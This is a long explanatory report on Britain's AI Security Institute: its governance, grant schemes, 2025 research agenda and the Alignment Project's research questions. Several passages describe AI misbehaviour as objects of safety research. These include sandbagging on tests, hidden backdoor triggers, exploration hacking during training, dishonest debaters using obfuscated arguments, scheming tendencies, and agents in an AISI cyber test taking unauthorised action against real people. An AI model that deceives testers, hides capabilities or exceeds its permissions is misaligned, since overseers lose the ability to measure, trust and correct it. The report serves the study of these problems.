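# Government AI safety institutes that write research agendas and then fund them

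## What is a government AI safety institute, and why would it fund outside research?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that studies what the most advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to prevent it. Its staff test new models, often before companies release them, and report their findings to ministers. Britain set up its institute in November 2023 and described it as the first of its kind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

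A few of these institutes also try to steer outside research. They publish a research agenda, which is a statement of the questions they think most need answering, and they pay researchers in universities and non-profit organisations to work on such questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the fullest example. An institute that does this can influence a young field both by naming its problems and by funding work on them.

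### What AISI is, and whom it answers to

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. They made the team permanent that November. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate AI systems through structured tests of what they can do and how well their safeguards hold, to drive foundational safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies and academics. From the start, the institute planned to pursue promising research directions that others were neglecting, either by doing the work itself or by supporting someone else to do it.

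AISI is well funded for a government AI safety institute. A column in Mint's *AI oversight* put its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency, and its technical staff at more than 100. In October 2026 the British government promised a further £120 million for testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

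AISI is not a regulator. Its founding document said it would not determine regulation, designate any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release one, and this still held three years later. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and relies on the companies' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

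This bears on the grants. An office that cannot give orders has to work through evidence, persuasion and money, and it can pay a university to study a problem without asking any company's permission. (The university may still need that permission later, if the study depends on a model that the company has not released.)

Until 2026 AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and answered to its Secretary of State. On 22 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced the break-up of DSIT. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office, the central department that serves the Prime Minister. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's senior appointments, including the one in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had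 until then been both AISI's Chief Technology Officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, which suggests how close the institute is to the centre of government.

When AISI opened its three grant schemes, it belonged to the department responsible for research funding in general. That responsibility has since moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, and AISI is now in a different department. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has a role in both, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* noted.

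### The change of name

AISI began as the AI *Safety* Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State at DSIT, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI *Security* Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with those issues.

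People disagree about whether this changed the substance of the work. Kyle said the work would stay the same, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that the focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to accept in full, because the founding document listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the things to evaluate, and included techniques for finding bias in training data among the tools the institute might build. Bias, at least, stopped being a focus. Critics saw a larger change. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of growing government interest in using frontier AI for defence, and warned that the systems have security weaknesses of their own.

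One older concern survived the change. Kyle's letter also covered the risk that the models themselves might be dangerous, even without a malicious user. Research on AI alignment addresses this concern by aiming for systems that do not attempt harmful actions their operators did not intend. AISI's largest grant scheme would later fund this research.

The episode is telling for anyone thinking about AISI as a funder because a minister changed the scope of the institute's research and announced it in a speech. In the same letter, Kyle said he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from, open or closed. Ministers do not normally speak that way to research councils, the public bodies that fund much of the research in British universities.

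### Who decides what when research gets funded

Any research grant involves three jobs. Somebody chooses the question, somebody judges the proposals, and somebody decides who gets the money.

In investigator-led funding, the researcher picks the topic. For example, a chemist who wants to study a new catalyst applies to a research council, which sends her proposal to other chemists. They comment on whether the idea is good and the plan feasible, a process called peer review. A panel made up largely of researchers then ranks the proposal against its rivals, and the council funds the highest-ranked proposals until the budget runs out.

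In directed funding, the funder picks the topic and invites researchers to propose ways of tackling it. For example, the government might want to know whether an AI system could help to bring down an electricity grid, and fund the best plan for finding out. Directed funding can still use peer review, because the funder can choose the question and leave judging the proposals entirely to outsiders.

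Many schemes fall between the two. AISI's Challenge Fund names priority areas, so it is mostly directed, but the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page also invites proposals on other topics relevant to safe and secure AI.

Britain traditionally shares out these jobs by the Haldane principle, usually summarised as ministers setting the budgets and researchers judging the proposals. It is named after Richard Haldane, a politician whose committee on the organisation of government reported in 1918. The committee held that a department should supervise research it needs for its own work, while research of more general use should go to bodies at arm's length from ministers. This distinction matters for AISI, and the research councils grew out of the arm's-length idea.

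Parliament wrote a version of the principle into the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. The Act defines it as the principle that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. The Secretary of State must have regard to this when funding or directing UK Research and Innovation, the body that brings the research councils together. Ministers can still favour broad fields, and the councils still run directed programmes.

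The duty in the 2017 Act does not bind AISI in the way it binds ministers' dealings with the research councils. It concerns money that goes to UK Research and Innovation, whereas AISI is an office inside a government department and makes its grants from departmental funds. AISI may use peer review and give outside reviewers as much weight as it likes, but the Act does not require it to. Other rules do apply. For example, government standards for grants expect departments to hold a competition unless they have a good reason not to, and officials must be able to justify what they spend. These rules protect against favouritism and waste, but they do not require scientists outside government to make the scientific judgements.

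This is consistent with Haldane's own reasoning, because a department that needs an answer may pay someone to find it. Lord Rothschild made the same case in a 1971 report to the government, likening the department to a customer and the researcher to a contractor. AISI's grants only partly fit this comparison. Some of the work is meant to help AISI test models and advise ministers, as a contractor's would. But AISI also wants its grants to build up a field of research that others can use, which is much closer to what the arm's-length bodies were for.

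### Why AISI pays outsiders

AISI funds outside researchers, rather than spending its whole budget on its own staff, partly because they have expertise it lacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, AISI has recruited specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences. But some of the risks it worries about arise from the way hospitals, banks or power companies use AI, and no single office can employ people with first-hand knowledge of all of those. AISI's systemic safety grants deal with risks of this sort, and it wanted researchers to work across disciplines and with industry.

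The institute does hire some of the experts it lacks, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing technical talent into government at salaries below the private sector's. Grants also reach people who would not apply for a job there, such as a professor with a laboratory to run or a researcher abroad who does not want to become a British civil servant. The Challenge Fund accepts applications from academic institutions and non-profit organisations both inside and outside the UK.

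AISI also has more research questions than its staff can answer. Its agenda covers six areas of risk, along with methods of measurement and research on solutions, and AISI describes its lists of future topics as samples. The same hundred or so technical people also have to test new models as companies produce them. Slow or speculative research would probably be the first work to slip in a busy month, and a university group can keep at it for longer. But a grant gets more questions answered only if the group would not have done the study anyway. When the UK government launched the Challenge Fund, its announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, gave priority to projects that would not happen without the money.

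AISI also wants the field to grow. It published its agenda partly to spur on other research bodies and encourage others to fund the same work. Its founding document had already described the development of advanced AI as too often out of reach for academics and civil society. Grants can help by providing money, contact with AISI's researchers and, in some cases, computing power. This is the hardest of the three reasons to check, because a list of funded projects doesn't show whether the researchers stayed in the field after their grants ended.

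Ministers also had an economic motive, which they put near the top of the Challenge Fund announcement. They argued that security research would raise public confidence in AI, so that more businesses would adopt it and the economy would grow. That may be true in the long run, but a good research project might well uncover a serious flaw in a system that people already use, and confidence would presumably fall in the short run.

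AISI cannot hand all of its work to outside researchers, because open grants can cover only questions it is willing to state in public. Some tests touch on national security and require secret knowledge, which the founding document gave as a reason for governments to run them. AISI does not publish all of its methods and objectives, and its public agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could serve both medicine and weapons.

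Whether AISI should choose the research questions as well as fund the work is a separate issue. The government could have given the same money to a research council and let academics propose what they liked. The strongest argument for letting AISI choose is that its staff see models before the public does and talk regularly to the companies that build them, so they may notice earlier which problems are becoming urgent. But a small group with one view of the risks could pull a whole field towards that view.

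The three UK schemes appear below in order of launch. The systemic safety grants began before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), so ministers could present the Challenge Fund as AISI's first grant fund. AISI published its research agenda in May 2025, and only the Alignment Project opened after that.

| Scheme | Launch | Size | Maximum grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | October 2024 (announced May 2024) | £4 million in the first phase, out of £8.5 million announced | £200,000 |
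| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million at launch | £1 million |

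## What does the UK institute's research agenda contain, and how were its priorities chosen?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its research agenda on 6 May 2025. The agenda covers six kinds of risk from AI, two lines of research on measuring what AI systems can do, and technical ways of preventing harm, which it calls "solutions". Under most headings, AISI described a problem, its current methods and examples of what it wanted to study next.

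Besides encouraging other funders, AISI used the agenda to look for collaborators and to show job-seekers the kind of people it hoped to hire. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the trade association techUK, includes statements from the day of release. In them, Peter Kyle presented the agenda as a way to give the public confidence in AI, and Jade Leung, then AISI's Chief Technology Officer, promised to share the institute's thinking with other researchers "where possible".

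### The six kinds of risk

| Domain | The risk | AISI's work in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People use AI to carry out cyber-attacks | More than 80 automated tests, plus sessions in which security experts probe a model by hand |
| Dual-use science | People misuse AI systems that are good at science | AISI withheld the details |
| Criminal misuse | AI helps people to commit other crimes | Requests for help with crimes, to see how often models comply |
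| Autonomous systems | AI takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight | 50 tasks that test whether a system could copy itself across the internet |
| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI disrupts markets, jobs or infrastructure | Plans to track how businesses and individuals use AI |
| Human influence | AI manipulates or deceives people | Laboratory studies with volunteers, and a survey of over a thousand people |

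The work on cyber misuse was among the most advanced. AISI already had tests of what models could do on their own, and it wanted to know how much the models would help a beginner. It planned to set hacking tasks for people with little skill, give some of them an AI model and the rest only the internet, and compare how far each group got.

The work on criminal misuse was at an earlier stage. AISI and other parts of government wrote questions such as how to embezzle money without the auditors noticing. They reworded the questions to make a larger set and put them to several models. Another language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the tests covered only text and single exchanges, and measured only whether the model complied. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing to help, but does not show that a criminal would succeed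 with its help.

To work out how autonomous systems might fail, AISI borrowed methods that engineers use for complicated systems in the nuclear and aviation industries. One of its main worries was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test so that people underestimate it. For example, the model might detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, behave well until a date by which testing would normally have finished, or misbehave so rarely that a short test would probably miss it.

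AISI's work on human influence also covers deception. The institute designed a game in which a detective chats with a hidden player and tries to guess the player's gender, while the player may have instructions to lie. A person or a chatbot can play either role, so the researchers can test how well a chatbot lies and how well it detects lies.

AISI called societal resilience a new research activity for 2025. It wanted to track problems such as people relying too much on AI, or AI agents making markets unstable by reacting to one another. It had already opened the systemic safety grants to fund outside research on these problems.

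### Measurement and solutions

The two lines of measurement research apply to every kind of risk. One, which AISI calls the science of evaluations, is mostly about whether test results are reliable. Long tests are expensive, so researchers may have only a few results for each model. AISI was developing a statistical method that also draws on results from related tasks and models, which should allow firmer conclusions from few runs.

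The other line of research, capabilities post-training, tries to find the most that a model can do. A model may fail a hacking test because nobody gave it the right tools or instructions, and a determined criminal might get it to do more. AISI therefore tries different prompts, builds extra tools and sometimes trains the model further before concluding that the model can't do a task.

Three teams work on solutions. The safeguards team studies measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and tries to defeat them. It also published AgentHarm, a set of tests for AI agents, and found that leading models often complied with malicious requests even when nobody tried to trick them. Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can download them and train the refusals away.

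Researchers in AI control look for ways to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to, for example by having other AI models monitor its work. The alignment team instead wants systems that do not try to cause harm.

AISI had already published much of this on 11 March 2025 in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which set out its plans for all three teams. Parts of the May text on safeguards repeat it almost word for word. In March, AISI said it would break alignment into smaller problems and then "funnel resources and energy" into them. It was keen to fund new alignment methods, ways of measuring whether those methods work, and research on how far AI systems could do alignment research themselves. By May it had chosen a narrower starting point, the honesty of AI systems.

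### How AISI chose its priorities

AISI gave three tests for a priority:

1. The risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security.
2. The most advanced AI systems make the risk particularly bad.
3. A government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solution.

AISI presented these as examples of the factors it considers, so there may be others. It did not say whether a topic has to meet all three, or how it chooses between two topics that do.

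Many risks pass the tests. Cyber-attacks on power stations pass easily. Emotional attachment to chatbots, which AISI also studies, is a less obvious case, but it might count as widespread harm if it affected millions of people. Bias could arguably pass the first test on the same grounds, since a biased system for deciding benefit claims could hurt very many people. Bias is presumably missing from the agenda because ministers had said in February that AISI would not focus on it.

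The third test fits awkwardly with giving grants. A government body is the obvious choice for work that depends on secret knowledge, but AISI also wanted more research in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve, which universities can do. Perhaps AISI meant that a public body is well placed to organise and fund such work. It did say it would promote outside research through grants and "problem books", which are collections of open research questions.

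AISI revealed even less about who helped it choose its priorities. The agenda contains ten lists of future topics, and the same sentence above each list says that AISI may expand it "through consultation with subject matter experts and informed by government priorities". That sentence covers only future additions. AISI probably consulted people about the original lists too, given how many outside researchers its staff work with, but it named no one. It also did not explain how it ranked the options or say which ones it rejected.

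AISI called the agenda a "snapshot in time" and said it could not publish the full scope because its work was sensitive. That justifies some of the gaps, since an attacker might use a list of rejected cybersecurity topics, for example, to work out what the government was not watching. But sensitivity is a weak reason for not explaining how AISI weighed research on attachment to chatbots against research on the job market.

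Some of the influences on the agenda are visible. Kyle announced the criminal misuse team in February, and by May criminal misuse was one of the six domains. AISI develops its cyber scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. For autonomous systems, it talks regularly to the companies that build the most advanced models. Many of the agenda's headings are also the names of teams AISI already had, so the agenda was probably more a description of work under way than a choice among alternatives. Research organisations often write agendas this way, but it means that earlier hiring decisions determined many of the priorities.

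### From a safety case to a research problem

AISI explained its reasoning far more fully for alignment. The day after the main agenda came out, AISI posted a separate agenda for its Alignment Team on an online forum. The team argued that no known technical method would reliably keep AI systems safe once they were more capable than people.

It also thought that researchers were badly coordinated. The most useful thing for one group to study depends on what other groups are doing, and few people can see the whole field. Researchers therefore tend to pick problems that are elegant or easy to test, and nobody works on the rest.

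The team's remedy starts with a safety case sketch, an outline of the argument and evidence that would show a system to be safe. The researchers take a proposed alignment method and write down the main claim it would have to support, such as "this system answers honestly". They then work out what else must be true for that claim to hold, and what evidence there is for each part. Where evidence is missing, they try to restate the gap as a precise problem in an existing field. They then look for people in that field who do not yet work on alignment, and fund them to solve it.

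For example, one gap in the team's sketches is that a model might behave well in every test and still act maliciously in some rare situation. The team turned this into the subproblem of finding the inputs that would trigger the bad behaviour. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can look for these inputs without decoding the entire model, and researchers who design supervision methods can assume that someone else will find them.

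Dividing the problem into pieces lets a mathematician work on one without first mastering the whole subject. AISI thought the problems already known could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. But the pieces may not combine into a solution, and if the original method doesn't work, much of the work on its parts may be wasted.

The team chose honesty as its first main claim because a deceptive system could hide the information people would need to keep it safe. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan was likely to cause harm, or use it for further alignment research without fear of sabotage. Honesty is easier to define than most human values, and people can sometimes check it. AISI accepted that honesty would not be enough, since an honest system can still be wrong.

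### An example: honesty through debate

The first method the team worked through was debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Irving, who later became AISI's Chief Scientist, is well placed to develop the idea, but his role also means that AISI's first detailed plan for alignment rests on a method that one of its own leaders helped invent.

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that people rate highly, but this fails when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One makes a claim and supports it with several steps. The other challenges the step it thinks is false, and the first has to break that step into smaller ones. This continues until a step is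 simple enough for the judge to check. A false claim should depend on at least one false step, and a good opponent should be able to show it to the judge. If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and training systems to win would also train them to be honest.

A dishonest system can sometimes build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, and the judge can check only whether one number divides another. The number is the product of two different 300-digit primes. The dishonest system claims that it is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. Then it splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false. The honest system can tell from quick mathematical tests that the number is not prime, but the tests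 do not reveal the divisors, so it has to guess which half to challenge. If it picks the wrong half, it is disputing a true claim and will lose.

The same thing happens at every round. After about a thousand halvings, the debate would reach a single number that the judge could check. The chance that the honest system had guessed correctly every time would be roughly one in 10^300. The dishonest system can't locate the divisor either, but it only has to keep cutting ranges in half.

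The dishonest system can produce its argument in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger. The honest system may need exponential time to refute it, which soon becomes too much for any computer. AISI conceded that, in theory, training by debate will therefore not produce even approximately honest systems. It listed whether real AI systems would argue this way as an open question, and wanted someone to build a dataset to test it.

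The team was working on a new version of the game, called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, still breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, now only has to give the probability that each step is true, rather than find the false step. In the example, the estimator could reply that the divisor might be in either half, and the prover could not show this was a bad estimate without finding the divisor.

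But the new game relies on what AISI calls stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates must not change the final answer. Many real arguments are unstable. If someone misunderstands the question at the start, for example, all of the later reasoning may be useless. AISI noted that theorems in other areas of computing show how to turn an unstable calculation into a stable one, and it asked whether anyone could prove something similar for arguments in ordinary language. A theoretical computer scientist could work on that problem without having studied AI safety.

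A better game would still leave most of the safety case to build. The team's sketch has four main claims that a developer would need to defend:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Each of these has gaps. A model might deliberately avoid certain actions during training so that training never reinforces them. AISI calls this exploration hacking and suggested training some models to do it, to study how to prevent it. Human judges might repeatedly make the same mistake, and a clever debater could steer every argument towards it. After release, people will ask the system questions unlike those in its training, so AISI proposed continuing to train it while it is in use.

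The last claim is harder to defend than it looks. The team hopes to prove "asymptotic guarantees", which show that a system will meet some standard if its developers give the training process enough resources, such as computing time and good human judgements. But the proofs usually still allow a small rate of error. If a system gives one dishonest answer in a million and the errors are random, most of them will do little damage. But a sufficiently capable system might give its one dishonest answer to the question where a lie would do the most harm, without changing the error rate. One idea is to average over many answers so that people never rely on a single one, though AISI did not claim that this would be enough when the stakes are high.

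One reader who commented on the post did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway. A respondent from AISI's side agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate, which partly answers the worry about wasted effort. The reader also warned that some of the problems could become as hard as alignment itself. For instance, if you model people in enough detail, every human error starts to look systematic. The respondent suggested a narrower version in which the judge is wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The debate would then have to detect whether those errors could change the answer and, if so, report that it was uncertain. The respondent admitted that this is still a large assumption about people, but it gives researchers a definite problem to work on.

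### Whether a newer agenda has replaced it

AISI does not seem to have published a new research agenda by the end of November 2026. In mid-November, its blog index had only one entry called "Research Agenda", from May 2025. At the end of the month, the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, still linked to the agenda. The link does not prove that anyone had recently reviewed the document. The same page still placed AISI inside DSIT, four months after the Prime Minister announced that department's break-up.

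AISI's priorities had changed in the meantime. In October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote in their November letter that AI systems were much closer to improving themselves without human involvement. They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

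That warning is close to what AISI had written about alignment in May 2025, and differs mainly in its urgency. In its agenda, the Alignment Team planned to work on honesty first and on AI systems that do research later, although it already expected such systems to play a large part in alignment work. By November 2026, AI research by AI systems was the main reason the directors were alarmed.

AISI also had work outside its 2025 agenda, which has no section on containing AISI's own experiments. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and in October it described how it was making its tests more secure. The government had also given it a diplomatic task. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

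None of these documents serves as a research agenda. AISI wrote the October post mainly for companies that build advanced AI, and addressed the letter to the Prime Minister. A university researcher who wanted to know in late 2026 which questions AISI most needed answered would have had to start from an eighteen-month-old list and work out the changes from AISI's blog.

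## How did the agenda become a call for proposals?

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, twelve weeks after it published its research agenda. The project offered funding and a new list of research questions for outsiders to work on. The list is far more detailed than the May agenda, and its section on complexity theory is longer than the agenda's whole section on alignment.

According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project had to address one of two challenges:

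1. How can people prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them?
2. How can people design AI systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place?

The call's first challenge is AI control and its second is AI alignment, so AISI built the call from the work of two of its three solutions teams. AISI wanted ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI systems. The May agenda also included criminals' use of chatbots for fraud, but someone who wanted to study that had little reason to apply.

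The Alignment Team had begun the promised problem books in May, when it ended its own agenda with seven empirical and seven theoretical problems. AISI admitted that many were not yet concrete enough to work on and promised further posts over the following weeks. The Alignment Project's list is a much fuller problem book, and it came with an offer to fund research on the problems.

### The disciplines

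AISI sorted the questions by academic field, so that a statistician or an economist could go straight to her own. The version it posted on an online forum, AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, has ten disciplines and a separate section on AI control, roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
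3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability (the study of the inner workings of models)
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Methods for post-training and elicitation
11. AI control

Most entries in the agenda explain a problem and why it matters, list some smaller questions and suggest what to read first. In several sections, AISI also separates established questions from those where it knows of no earlier work. This format suits the Alignment Team's plan to recruit specialists who do not yet work on alignment.

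AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an AI system claims that a bridge design is safe and cites five simulations, each with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if they all rely on the same doubtful figure for the strength of the steel. AISI worries that people will trust a claim too much because the evidence for it looks more varied than it is. It also needs an answer for its own theory, because the proof that prover-estimator debate works assumes that some of the evidence is independent.

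AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints when developers keep training it for new tasks, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate. With such a limit, a company could presumably work out how much it could retrain the model before having to test it again.

In *Cognitive Science*, AISI asks psychologists whether developers should give more weight to confident judgements. Suppose three people compare two answers from a model. Two slightly prefer the first but admit they are guessing, while the third knows the subject and is sure the second is better. If the developers count votes, they will train the model to give the worse answer. They could instead give less weight to choices people were unsure about, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

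AISI also suggests pooling the judgements of many people, but this has the same problem as the five simulations. People tend to have similar biases, so pooling their judgements doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

Economists could work on how to model an AI system with limited reasoning ability. Alignment theorists often model these limits as a shortage of computing power, as in the debate over the 600-digit number. AISI asks whether other approaches, perhaps from behavioural economics, would predict meaningfully different behaviour from powerful AI systems. Besides running out of time to calculate, people stick with defaults and dislike losses more than they value equal gains. An AI system might also have quirks that a limit on computing power would not capture.

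### Which questions came from the agenda

All seven theoretical problems that the Alignment Team listed in May reappear in the July section on complexity theory, some almost word for word. The main change is that AISI had become more precise. In May, for example, the team asked whether prover-estimator debate could work with a prover that was worse at estimating probabilities, but the proof it hoped to improve was unpublished. By July the proof was out, and AISI could point mathematicians to the exact theorem.

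Other questions changed more between the agenda and the call for proposals. AISI's May agenda had one sentence on the mistakes that human judges make repeatedly. By July, AISI had turned this into work for two very different groups of researchers. It asked complexity theorists whether the estimator in a debate could block questions that exploit the judges' biases, an approach that takes the biases as given and tries to design around them.

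Cognitive scientists got eight questions, mostly about improving raters' judgements in the first place. Would it help if raters discussed their views before scoring an answer, or if they could question the model? Could they tell which of two copies of a model was right if one copy pointed out flaws in the other's argument? Some of these remedies have drawbacks. If raters take twice as long over each answer, for instance, they produce half as much training data, so the model might end up no better.

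The problem of finding inputs that make a model act maliciously, which AISI calls "eliciting bad contexts", also came from the May agenda. In July it appeared in the same words under both complexity theory and learning theory, with two suggested approaches.

The first suggestion assumes that researchers understand a model's overall plan but not the details of each step. A mathematician could represent this as a small, readable circuit that calls larger functions nobody fully understands. Some results show that it can be very hard to detect a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. But most methods of encryption need large circuits, so AISI asks whether those results still hold when the top-level circuit is small. If there is less room to hide a trigger, it might be possible to find one.

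The second suggestion comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that uses geometry to study how models learn. Researchers in this area can measure how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in its training data. AISI asks, as the Alignment Team had in May, whether they could work backwards from a particular change in behaviour to the change in the data that would cause it.

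AISI's control work also moved from the agenda to the call. In the agenda, AISI noted that earlier studies had used language models in place of human auditors, and said it wanted research on real auditors. In the call, it asked cognitive scientists to run trials with people who check the suspicious actions of AI systems. Nearly every action an auditor sees will be harmless, so it is hard to stay alert for the rare harmful one.

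### Which areas were new

The May agenda mentioned learning theory mainly as a way to find out whether training had settled on the intended behaviour. The call has a section on training dynamics, the study of how a model changes during training, and much of it is not in the agenda. AISI wants to be able to predict partway through training what kind of model will emerge. A company could then step in if the model was about to develop a tendency to scheme, before anyone was harmed and before the company had spent the rest of the training budget.

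One of the new questions is about critical periods. A kitten that cannot use one eye in its first months may never see well with it, even if the eye is later healthy. Artificial neural networks seem to have similar periods, and AISI asks which of their abilities have to form early and which they can learn at any time. If a model's goals form early, safety training at the end might come too late to change them.

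Other questions in this section are less closely related to the two challenges. For example, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error by about the same proportion, and AISI asks what determines that proportion. It also asks why certain common engineering tricks work so well. AISI argues that nobody can steer a process they do not understand, which is reasonable, but answers to some of these questions would probably also help companies build more capable models.

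The other clear addition is heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to believe a mathematical claim without proving it. For example, mathematicians expect each digit from 0 to 9 to make up a tenth of the digits of pi, because they see no reason for any digit to be more common, but nobody has proved it. AISI wants to put such arguments into a form that a computer can check.

If a model does something disastrous once in ten billion conversations, testers are unlikely to see it happen, but they might be able to estimate the risk from the model's structure. AISI also asks for a proof of the conjecture that, roughly, an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it.

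The main agenda does not cover heuristic arguments. The Alignment Team had mentioned the conjecture in May, in a short note on problems set by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. So the idea for this part of the call came from outside AISI, and AISI offered to fund work on it.

### What AISI said about its choices

In the forum version of the call, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". AISI left this remark out of the website version, perhaps because it would not have mattered to readers who had never heard of that community, such as some cryptographers.

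AISI did not explain in its introduction to the list how it knew which areas were underrated. An area can be neglected because nobody has noticed it, or because people have looked at it and decided it is unlikely to work. AISI clearly thought debate, for example, deserved more attention, but at least one reader of the Alignment Team's agenda had considered it and was doubtful.

AISI was more open about why some sections were much more detailed than others. It told readers not to treat detail as a sign of importance, because much of the difference came from what its teams and their collaborators had already worked on. On the forum, it added that this was why so many of the alignment questions were about debate and other forms of scalable oversight. It hoped to cover the other areas in similar detail in later versions.

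The collaborators also wrote some of the text. The section on control, for example, appeared as Stastny, Korbak and colleagues' *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (2025). One of those colleagues, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in AI control.

Even with the caveat, the difference in detail still affects applicants. Under complexity theory, someone interested in debate could choose from ten numbered questions with references. The "moonshots" entry at the end of the same section invites entirely new ways of building advanced AI safely, but it has only a short explanation and some suggested reading, with no example questions. AISI may have considered the two topics equally important, but a researcher could start on debate much sooner.

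### Why there was so much theory

About half of the disciplines on the list are branches of mathematics or close to it, and at least one early commentator was surprised at how theoretical the list was. The emphasis on theory was deliberate. In August 2025, Geoffrey Irving advertised the fund and an accompanying conference on a discussion site for users of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs. In the thread, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) wrote that a core theme was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory to work on safety. He also wanted experts in software verification, which has no heading of its own on the list.

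Another user, Shreyas Srinivas, asked, "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving replied with links to the agenda and its section on complexity theory. In that section, AISI argues that people and weaker AI systems will have to supervise stronger ones, and that complexity theory can show when this could work, when it is impossible and how large the errors might be.

Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argued in her statement for AISI that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution has to be "robust to optimization pressure". Training is a search for whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If a safety method has a loophole, a long enough search may well find it, even if the researchers who tested the method did not. A proof could rule out such a loophole. Lincoln was one of the project's expert advisers, so her support for the list is not independent.

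Proofs also have weaknesses, and some of AISI's questions are about them. The theorem behind prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but the method for constructing one takes exponential time. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable in general, and asks for reasonable assumptions under which a faster method would work. Without them, nobody could build the system the theorem describes. For the problem of rare failures, AISI said it would welcome even a "galactic algorithm", one that is efficient in theory but useless at any realistic scale.

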